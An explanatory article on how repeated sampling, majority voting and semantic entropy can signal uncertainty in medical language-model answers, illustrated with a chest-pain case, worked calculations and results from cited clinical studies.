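# Repeated Sampling, Majority Voting and Answer Disagreement as Uncertainty Signals in Medical AI

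## What can a model's disagreement with itself tell a clinician?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Doctors and researchers ask these models clinical questions, such as which diagnosis is most likely, which test to order first, or how urgently a patient needs care. Because the models usually choose their words partly by chance, they can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore ask the question several times, take the most common answer as the final one, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that a clinician should look at the case.

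In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sharp chest pain and shortness of breath. A doctor gives the model the patient's history and examination findings and asks for the single most likely diagnosis. The doctor does this ten times, each in a new session (a run), so that no answer can draw on an earlier one. Six runs give pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), three give pneumonia, and one gives pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). The vote share, which is the fraction of runs that gave the most frequent answer, is 0.6.

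### Why the same patient gets different answers

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and starts the calculation again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To get the probabilities, one divides each score by a number called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides by the sum over all four tokens. The temperature therefore controls how much chance enters the choice:

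| Token and its score | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1.0 | Chance at temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (2.5) | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Token 2 (1.35) | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Token 3 (1.0) | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Token 4 (−1.0) | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. At temperature 0.5, the model draws the top token about seven times in eight, and at 2.0 it does so less than half the time. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

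A single sampled token can change the model's answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the model's explanation has reached the words "pain on breathing in suggests", and the next token can begin either "a clot" or "an infection". The rest of the explanation builds on whichever is drawn, so two runs on the same patient can end in different diagnoses, embolism in one and pneumonia in the other.

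Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model's output repeatable. Busy servers process several requests together in a batch, the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and rounding then changes the last digits of the scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are nearly tied, this is enough to change which one the model picks. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using clinical prompts at temperature 0. When their machine handled one request at a time, twenty identical calls always gave identical texts. When it was handling other requests at the same time, four of the twelve test conditions produced more than one text. The changes were modest. In a triage prompt, for example, the model recommended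 the same urgent action each time but attributed it to different kinds of shock. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this numerical noise hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably changes those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter (2026), a company that resells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting, and changing it has no effect.

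Differences between runs can change the orders a model places for a patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave their two models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, where the model could order tests, drugs and referrals, and ran each task five times on identical input. They measured how often two runs of the same task produced different orders. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.7 increased that rate from 0.08 to 0.29 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.33 to 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B. In one task about a patient's magnesium level, one run requested a gram of medication and another only recorded an observation. The team claims only that such divergence exists, since both models are small and failed most of the tasks, and a frontier model might show none of it. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) likewise found that small models became less consistent on MedQA, a set of medical exam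 questions, as the temperature rose.

An older experiment resembles the invented chest-pain case. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) gave the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 the history and examination findings of 10,000 simulated patients in five separate sessions. They sorted the resulting diagnoses into broad groups such as cardiovascular or pulmonary. At least three of the five sessions agreed on the group for 56% of patients, at least four for 22%, and all five for 5%. In each session ChatGPT created its own weighting of 44 clinical variables for the whole dataset, so the figures measure agreement between five scoring schemes. They are probably less informative about how much its answers would vary if a doctor described one patient five times.

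Current models answer exam questions much more consistently. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Assessment*, published in May 2026, reports five runs each of six multimodal models on a 240-question national licensing examination. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, averaged at least 0.96 for every model. The form of the question probably explains part of the difference. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two models with sampling switched on, open-ended prompts about treatment and triage produced between 14 and 20 different texts in 20 calls, while a prompt to read one laboratory value out of a note produced one text from one model and three from the other. A vote share of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the temperature and the kind of question.

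### Choosing an answer and measuring doubt

The doctor can use the ten runs in two ways. One is to take a vote across them, which gives pulmonary embolism. The result would be the same if all ten runs had given that diagnosis, or if only four had and the other six had split evenly between two others. The other way is to look at how the runs divided, whichever diagnosis won, to decide whether this case needs a closer look.

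A disagreement score is any number that rises as the runs diverge. The simplest is one minus the vote share, which is 0.4 here. Another is the fraction of pairs of runs that differ, which Bellibatlu and colleagues used for orders. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 18 match (15 among the embolism runs and 3 among the pneumonia runs), so 27 differ and the score is 0.6. When the answers are free text, someone must first decide which of them mean the same thing, and semantic entropy is a score built around that step.

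Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced repeated sampling with a majority vote to raise accuracy, mostly on arithmetic and commonsense questions. They noted in passing that the share of runs agreeing with the winning answer was "highly correlated with accuracy" on school mathematics problems, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

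Either use works only if the runs are drawn at random. Software often lets the user fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws. With a fixed seed and an otherwise unchanged system, all ten runs give the same answer, and the vote share is 1.0 for any question. Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't show how wording affects the answer. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, a study from September 2024, tested ChatGPT version 4 on 391 simulated patients, using nine different prompts ten times each. It separated repeatability, which is consistency across repeats of one prompt, from reproducibility, which is consistency across different prompts about the same patient. Vote share measures repeatability, so it can't show whether all ten runs would have shifted together if the doctor had described the chest pain in other words.

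Treating disagreement as a sign of doubt assumes that a model will give varying answers when it lacks the knowledge to answer and consistent answers when it has that knowledge. Plausibly, this happens because a model that training left with no strong preference among several diagnoses gives them similar probabilities, so its answer changes from one sample to the next. Wang and colleagues made a related guess about reasoning, that correct lines of thought converge on one answer while mistaken ones lead to different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls errors that vary in this way confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In its medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes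 G12D, although the instructions are identical, so asking again exposes the error.

Many errors have a systematic cause, such as faulty training data or flawed reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these errors from the scope of their method and state that it does not guarantee factual answers. A model that learned a wrong dose in training can repeat it in every run. In the June 2026 study *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, DeepSeek gave the wrong volume for flushing the line after epinephrine in all three English runs, while ChatGPT was right in all three. In Chinese, DeepSeek was right all three times and ChatGPT was wrong twice. DeepSeek's answers matched across runs in both languages, even though the English ones were wrong.

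Agreement between runs shows that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. On the licensing examination, the best single-run score among the ten models tested was 92.92%, so every model missed at least 17 of the 240 questions. Yet a kappa of 0.96 means that two runs of one model differed on fewer than ten questions on average, so a good part of the errors must have recurred across runs. If all ten runs had given pulmonary embolism for the chest-pain patient, an eleventh probably would too, but the doctor would still need the scan to confirm the diagnosis.

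Disagreement doesn't prove error either. Sharp chest pain and breathlessness fit an embolism, pneumonia and pericarditis, and a doctor with the same notes might list all three. Some of the disagreement may come from information missing from the notes, in which case a blood test or a scan would help more than a better model.

### How to tell whether a doubt score works

Testing whether a score is useful requires cases whose correct answers are known. Suppose the doctor tries the ten-run procedure on ten patients, including the one with chest pain, and later learns every diagnosis. A scan has confirmed the chest-pain patient's embolism.

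| Vote share | Patients | Most frequent answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 (the chest-pain patient) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The voted answer is right for eight of the ten patients. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. Two wrong and eight right answers make 16 pairs. If the uncertainty score is one minus the vote share, the wrong answer at 0.6 scores higher than all eight right ones. The wrong answer at 0.1 scores higher than four, ties with two and scores lower than two. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over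 30 combinations of question sets and now dated models such as LLaMA 2.

AUROC describes how the cases are ordered but doesn't specify how to use that order. If a doctor accepts every answer with a vote share of at least 0.8 and reviews the rest, coverage, the share of cases accepted without review, is 80%. Accepted accuracy, the share of those cases with correct answers, is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. The doctor reviews the chest-pain patient, whose answer was correct, and the patient with a vote share of 0.4, whose answer was wrong, but accepts the wrong answer that nine runs agreed on. Accepting only unanimous answers would raise accepted accuracy to 100% in this tiny batch but reduce coverage to 40%. Accepted accuracy means little without coverage, because almost any system looks good on its few easiest cases.

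Vote share is well calibrated as a confidence value when about 60 of every 100 answers with a vote share of 0.6 are correct. If only 40 are correct, vote share overstates the model's accuracy on those answers. In the batch of ten, the average vote share is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.80, so vote share is five points too high overall, though ten patients are far too few to judge calibration.

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still not show a clinician which answers to doubt. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated. Over 100 patients, it is right about 80 and wrong about 20. If a clinician has time to review only 20 of those patients and wants the most doubtful ones, the confidence scores can't help, because they are all the same. Each of the 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is tied,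 so the AUROC is 0.5, and any confidence threshold would accept either all the answers or none of them.

A model can also rank its cases perfectly but report misleading probabilities. If it attaches 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, even though the answers marked 98% are always wrong. This second fault is much easier to repair. With enough cases whose answers are known, a hospital can replace each reported value with the accuracy observed at that value, so 98% would become 0%. The same correction would leave the model that always reports 80% still reporting 80% for every patient.

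## Does majority voting make medical answers more accurate?

Self-consistency is a form of majority voting in which the model writes out its reasoning in each run before the vote. It raises accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong, so its value in medicine depends on the mix of questions. The gains were large for some 2022 models but are mostly small for recent ones.

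### How the vote works

Wang and colleagues set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Write a prompt that makes the model reason before it answers. Theirs contained a few solved examples, each with its reasoning written out.
2. Run the prompt many times at a temperature above 0. They used 40 runs per question and temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each run, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

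Majority voting returns the answer *a* with the largest value of Σ 1[*aᵢ* = *a*], where *aᵢ* is the answer from run *i* of *m*, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. For the chest-pain patient, embolism has the largest sum, 6. Two runs that reach it by different arguments count as two votes.

In two studies, giving more weight to the runs that the model was more confident in did not make the vote reliably more accurate than a plain count. Wang and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a Google model, on school mathematics problems. The vote weighted by probability (adjusted for length) was right 74.1% of the time, and the plain count 74.4%. The results were close because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its runs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared confidence-weighted votes with plain ones in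 280 combinations of method, question set and model, and found that none of the weighted votes was reliably better.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent runs has a 0.70 chance of giving the right one. A majority vote is right when at least three runs are right. The probability that exactly three are right is 0.309, because there are ten possible sets of three runs and each has a probability of 0.7³ × 0.3². The probability is 0.360 for exactly four and 0.168 for all five, so the vote has a 0.84 chance of being right. If each run has only a 0.40 chance, the vote has a 0.32 chance.

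| Chance of a right answer per run | One run | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 | approaches 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 | approaches 0 |
| Half the questions of each kind | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | approaches 0.50 |

On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting over five runs raises accuracy only from 0.55 to 0.58, because the loss on questions the model usually gets wrong offsets most of the gain on those it usually gets right. With very many runs, the vote is wrong on every question of the first kind and right on every question of the second, so accuracy falls to 0.50, below that of a single run.

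Clinical questions usually have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win a vote with less than half of the runs. Suppose the right diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, and a model names it in 30% of its runs and each of seven other diagnoses in 10%. A single run is wrong 70% of the time, but with enough runs embolism wins the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point with the same 30% figure. It also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of runs, which is true only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. If the model named pneumonia in 40% of runs and embolism in 30%, extra runs would make the wrong diagnosis more likely to win.

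Majority voting can make answers less accurate on difficult questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared the expected accuracy of a 64-run vote with that of a single run, using small models and difficult science problems, and found that voting lowered accuracy on most of the problems. The study also tested whether two signals from a few runs, the level of agreement and the spread of the token probabilities, could identify in advance which questions to vote on. Neither could. A hospital can measure whether voting helps on average over cases with known answers, but even if it does, voting can still make the model less accurate on some group of those cases.

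### The first medical results

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues compared a 40-run vote with a single reasoned answer at temperature 0. On the school mathematics problems, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3, but only from 4.1% to 7.3% for the much smaller UL2. PaLM gained less on commonsense questions, between 1.1 and 6.3 percentage points.

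Later the same year, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the paper that introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM, tested majority voting on medical questions. It used 11 runs of Flan-PaLM, the general model Med-PaLM was built on. The questions came from three sets: MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer about a research abstract.

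| Question set | One direct answer | One reasoned answer | Vote of 11 reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3% | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| MedMCQA | 56.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| PubMedQA | 79.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |

The paper compares voting with direct answers, which mixes the effect of voting with the effect of reasoning. The fairer comparison is with a single reasoned answer, shown in the middle column. Voting raised accuracy over that baseline by 7.3 points on MedQA and 4.0 on MedMCQA, but lowered it by 2.0 on PubMedQA. PubMedQA has only 500 test questions, so the drop amounts to ten questions.

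Voting had a similar record with the successor model, Med-PaLM 2, which *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) tested on nine question sets. An 11-run vote beat direct answers on five, lost on three and tied on one. The largest gain was on MedQA, from 79.7% to 83.7%, and the largest loss was on PubMedQA, from 79.2% to 74.0%. The PubMedQA loss was probably due more to the prompt than to voting. After the team searched for a better prompt, a single run scored 79.8% and an 11-run vote scored 81.8%.

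The same team also tried a method called ensemble refinement. The model first wrote 11 answers with explanations, then read all 11 and wrote a new answer. It repeated this second stage 33 times, and the most frequent new answer became the final one. This method beat the plain vote on eight of the nine sets and reached 85.4% on MedQA, but it required 44 calls to the model for each question.

Medprompt, a prompting method from Microsoft, improves majority voting by shuffling the answer options before each run (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, whatever the options contain. If a model leans towards option A when it doesn't know the answer, five runs with the options in the same order may all give A, and the vote will look confident. Shuffling spreads those votes across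 different diagnoses, while an answer that the model picks for its content keeps getting votes wherever it appears in the list.

Medprompt also put five similar solved questions before each new one, with reasoning written by GPT-4. With the whole method, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, the first score above 90% on that test. Nori and colleagues added the components one at a time and attributed 2.2 percentage points to the shuffled five-run vote and 3.4 to the written reasoning. They warned that these shares depend on the order in which the components are added. Using 11 runs and 20 solved examples raised the score to 90.6%, or about five more correct answers out of 1,273.

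A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview, a new kind of model trained to reason at length before answering, outperformed the method. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no voting. Voting over shuffled options still raised its accuracy on every question set, but there was little room for improvement. The researchers suspected that 96% was close to the highest meaningful score on MedQA, because some of its questions contain labelling errors or lack necessary information.

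Reasoning may also make majority voting less effective. Althoubi tested the same models with reasoning on and off across five question sets, none of them medical. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A right answer that appears in only 30% of runs wins the vote if every wrong answer is less common, as in the embolism example, but loses if most of the wrong answers are the same.

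### What voting adds to more recent models

Results from 2025 and 2026 show small average gains and some losses. *O1 Replication Journey* (2025) found that voting helped Qwen2.5-72B more on medical questions when each run reasoned step by step. In *MMedAgent-RL* (2025), a three-run vote raised the average accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 60.9% to 62.0% across five sets of questions about medical images.

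The clearest comparison for newer models comes from an examination for plastic surgeons in training. *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education*, published in March 2026, ran 14 models five times each and reported their average and majority-vote accuracy. Results for the nine highest-scoring models follow, with Fleiss' kappa measuring agreement among the five runs. Fleiss' kappa is the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two runs, and 1 again means perfect agreement.

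| Model | Average of five runs | Vote of five | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2% | 90% | 0.969 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 87.0% | 90% | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 89% | 0.873 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 85% | 0.936 |
| Llama 4 | 80.6% | 82% | 0.955 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% | 76% | 0.950 |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.8% | 74% | 0.955 |
| ERNIE 5 | 72.2% | 71% | 0.795 |
| Falcon H1 | 69.0% | 69% | 1.000 |

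Majority voting can raise or lower a model's accuracy only when its answers vary between runs. Falcon H1 gave the same answers in all five runs, so voting could not change them. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as consistent. The two models that gained most from voting, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the least consistent of the nine. ERNIE 5 was even less consistent, but voting lowered its accuracy by about a point.

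Results are equally mixed for other medical tasks. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, from 2026, found that voting significantly improved one of four models. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, from March 2026, used small models to detect cognitive impairment from speech and scored them by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On the validation data, voting at temperature 0 did not change the score of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and lowered the scores of two others by 0.03. On the test data, it raised the same LLaMA model's score by 0.05 and barely changed the other two, so the validation results gave no reason to use voting for the one model that later gained from it.

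A majority vote can also fail even when some runs give the right answer. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, a 2026 study, used GPT-5-mini to rate the quality of published research, running it five times for each rating. At least one of the five runs exactly matched the human consensus in 78% of cases, but voting had little effect on performance because it selects the right rating only when that rating is the most frequent.

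Repeated runs may be more useful for deciding when not to answer than for choosing an answer by vote. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this outside medicine, on models that carry out tasks in several steps. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 0 to 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered.

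### Votes across different models and physicians

Majority voting over repeated samples from one model cannot correct the model when its most likely answer to a question is wrong. A second model with different training, or a physician, may answer that question correctly. A large study of written cases tested both possibilities.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals post and solve cases. Physicians had submitted 40,762 sets of diagnoses for these cases. The team gave the same cases to five models, all now dated: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4. Each model ranked its five most probable diagnoses.

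To combine the lists, a program first translated every diagnosis into a code from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, so that synonyms counted as one answer. Each diagnosis earned 1 point for first place in a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight for the source and added them up. With equal weights, a diagnosis that three sources put second earns 1.5 points and beats one that a single source puts first. The team set the weights from accuracy on one fifth of the cases and measured performance on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases.

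All five models together clearly beat each model alone when the correct diagnosis only had to appear in the top five. When it had to come first, the group beat four of the models and roughly equalled the best one. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities would therefore gain more from the combination than one who wants a single diagnosis.

Groups that combined physicians and models were the most accurate. Adding one model to a single physician or a group of physicians consistently raised accuracy, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Adding physicians also made the models more accurate, although four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician still named it 30% to 38% of the time, and most often put it first.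 Zöller and colleagues conclude that physicians and models make different kinds of errors, which allows members of a group to correct one another. They tested this on written cases with complete solutions, so it is unknown whether patients with incomplete records would benefit.

Weighting votes matters when models differ in quality, because several weak models can outvote a strong one in an unweighted vote. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a majority vote across models scored 52.2% on general question sets, against 55.6% for the best single model. Unweighted votes have done somewhat better in medicine. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* (April 2026) pooled 25 answers to each of 203 questions, five from each of five older models. The pooled vote scored 84.2%, compared with 84.0% for the best model, ChatGPT-o1, and 68.5%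 for the weakest, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The vote would therefore mainly help a user who didn't know beforehand which model was best.

*Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, published in August 2026, tested models on grading complications after liver surgery using the Clavien-Dindo scale, which ranks them by severity. A vote among open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) gave the correct grade in 78.6% of cases, slightly more than any individual model in the study. Adding GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to the vote raised accuracy to 79.4%.

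### Voting on treatment plans

A treatment plan is harder to vote on than an exam question because it has several parts, and two plans can agree on the main treatment but differ in its duration. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, which covered 30 real patients at a German hospital, ten each with pancreatic, gastric and colorectal cancer. All had undergone surgery, and the question was what should come next.

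The team gave GPT-5.4 Thinking a structured summary of each case and the relevant guidelines, but no web access. They ran each case in three separate sessions on different days and took the majority recommendation. A surgical oncologist compared the majority recommendation with the German guidelines. It counted as concordant only if both the main strategy and the details matched.

The majority recommendation followed the guidelines in 21 of 30 cases (70%). It deviated in a detail in four cases and in the main strategy in five. The hospital's tumour board, the specialists who had decided the patients' actual treatment, also followed the guidelines in 21 cases, and both did so in 17. The 70% measures agreement with guidelines and isn't a direct measure of accuracy, because a frail patient, for example, may be better off without the recommended chemotherapy.

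Majority voting did not visibly improve concordance with the German guidelines. Of the 90 individual runs, 67 (74%) were concordant, compared with 70% after voting. The difference amounts to about one patient in 30, too few to show that voting did harm. When the model deviated from the guidelines for a patient, it usually did so in at least two of the three runs.

The runs also disagreed fairly often. Across 90 combinations of case and guideline (German, European or American), all three runs agreed in 61 (68%). Recommendations varied more for colorectal cancer than for pancreatic cancer, and only half of the colorectal recommendations were concordant. After surgery for colorectal cancer, the choice depends on several tumour features, and for some patients the guidelines allow either chemotherapy or observation. When two runs recommend chemotherapy and one recommends observation, the minority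 answer may be just as defensible.

Krollmann and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one vote discards a minority recommendation that a real tumour board would have discussed. The three runs also cannot exchange arguments or ask for missing information. *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, published in October 2025, reports that several copies of GPT-4 corrected most initially wrong answers to US licensing exam questions by deliberating as a group. However, copies that read each other's arguments are not independent runs, so their final agreement is a weaker sign of how certain the model was at the start.

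A further difficulty arises if a program votes on the parts of a plan separately. Suppose three runs each recommend two drugs for the same patient:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Run 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Run 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority for each drug | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose three runs recommend drugs A and B, A and C, and B and C. If a program takes a majority vote on each drug separately, each drug gets two votes out of three, so the program prescribes all three, a plan that no run proposed. Every run chose exactly two drugs, perhaps because three together would be too toxic, but voting on each drug separately loses that restriction. It can also select too few drugs. If the runs recommend A with B, A with C and A with D, only A has a majority, so the patient receives one drug although every run recommended two.

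Voting on whole plans avoids invented combinations, because the winner is always a plan that some run wrote. In the table above, though, each plan has one vote, so none wins. For free text, Nori and colleagues suggested in 2023 choosing the answer closest to all the others, but did not test this. That method would also produce a tie here, because each plan shares exactly one drug with each of the other two.

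One could also vote first on the main strategy, and then on the details among only the runs with the winning strategy. If three runs return three months of chemotherapy, six months of chemotherapy, and observation, chemotherapy wins two to one and the duration is tied. A clinician then has to choose the duration, and should also see the observation answer if the guideline permits observation.

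## How is disagreement measured when answers are free text?

On a multiple-choice question, a program can tell whether two runs agree by comparing the answer letters. With free text, it has to compare meanings. Suppose a scan has confirmed the chest-pain patient's embolism and the doctor asks the model about treatment. One run gives "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" (a drug that prevents clots), and another gives "5 mg of apixaban every morning and evening". The wording differs but the advice is the same. A third run gives "apixaban 50 mg twice a day", which adds only one digit to the first answer but is ten times the dose. A useful disagreement score has to count the first two answers as the same and the third as different.

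### Why comparing words is not enough

Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, measured how much a model's wording changes when it answers the same question repeatedly. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 1.5 4B) and the small closed model GPT-4.1-nano answered each of 100 consumer health questions ten times. The temperature was 0.2, a low setting that developers often choose to keep answers stable.

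After the program removed capitalization and punctuation, an average of 76% to 99% of a model's ten answers to a question were still distinct. The most frequent text accounted for only 11% to 26% of runs, and the minimum possible with ten runs is 10%. A hospital that used exact wording as its disagreement score would therefore send almost every question to a clinician.

Most of this variation was paraphrase. Gemma 3 4B wrote ten different texts when asked about afibrinogenemia, an inherited lack of the clotting protein fibrinogen. All described the same rare bleeding disorder, though one added that it often appears in infancy and another that the bleeding often affects joints and muscles. Buskila also compared the runs using BERTScore, a similarity measure based on numerical representations of words in context, on which identical texts score 1. Each model's average similarity between runs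 was between 0.94 and 0.97.

Those high values are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Buskila warns, such measures rarely give low scores. In his own results, every model's answers had a BERTScore of about 0.85 against the reference answers, yet a second language model that graded the answers for correctness and safety gave average marks ranging from 0.45 to 0.76.

Counting shared words can be just as misleading. On a question about the genetic cause of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a condition that produces benign bone growths, MedGemma's answer incorrectly gave the gene GNAS, while GPT-4.1-nano's gave EXT1 and EXT2, matching the reference answer. MedGemma's answer still shared slightly more words with the reference. A wrong gene in an otherwise similar sentence hardly changes the overlap, and a wrong dose probably wouldn't either.

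### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy measures how widely the runs spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. Answer A entails answer B if B must be true whenever A is true.
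3. Put answers that entail each other into the same semantic cluster.
4. Estimate the probability *p* of each cluster.
5. Compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the clusters.

Another language model usually does the entailment test. It takes the question and two answers and labels the relation between the answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). It needs the question because an answer such as "5 mg" is not a complete claim on its own. To reduce the number of comparisons, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches.

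For the chest-pain patient, the cluster probabilities are 0.6 for embolism, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.1 for pericarditis. Embolism contributes −0.6 × ln 0.6 = 0.31 to the entropy, pneumonia 0.36 and pericarditis 0.23. The total is 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the program had treated ten differently worded answers as separate, each would have had a probability of 0.1 and the entropy would have been ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

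| How ten runs divide into clusters | Vote share | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3 and 1 (the chest-pain patient) | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Ten clusters of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Three of these rows have a vote share of 0.6 but different entropies, because entropy also depends on how the minority runs divide. Four runs that agree on one alternative diagnosis produce lower entropy than four runs with four different alternatives. But a six-to-four split between embolism and pneumonia may deserve as much of a doctor's attention as six votes for embolism and four unrelated guesses.

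The highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of runs, which is 1.61 for five runs and 2.30 for ten. A threshold chosen with ten runs therefore needs adjusting before it is used with five.

### Using token probabilities or counting runs

The original version of semantic entropy estimates *p* from token probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a cluster's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities, rescaled so that all the clusters add up to 1. The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. To correct for this, Farquhar and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification.

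Discrete semantic entropy sets *p* to the fraction of runs in each cluster, as in the calculation for the chest-pain patient. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. In the 2024 evaluation, it performed about as well as the original version.

The two versions can give different values for the same ten runs. If the token probabilities implied 0.70 for embolism, 0.25 for pneumonia and 0.05 for pericarditis, the entropy would be 0.75 rather than 0.90. As the number of runs grows, the share of runs giving each answer approaches the model's actual probability for that answer.

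Some medical systems change the formula. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a system in which every run returns a list of possible diagnoses. The system puts two diagnoses in one cluster if the entailment model gives a probability of at least 0.7 in each direction. It then counts the diagnoses from all the runs and divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of clusters, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

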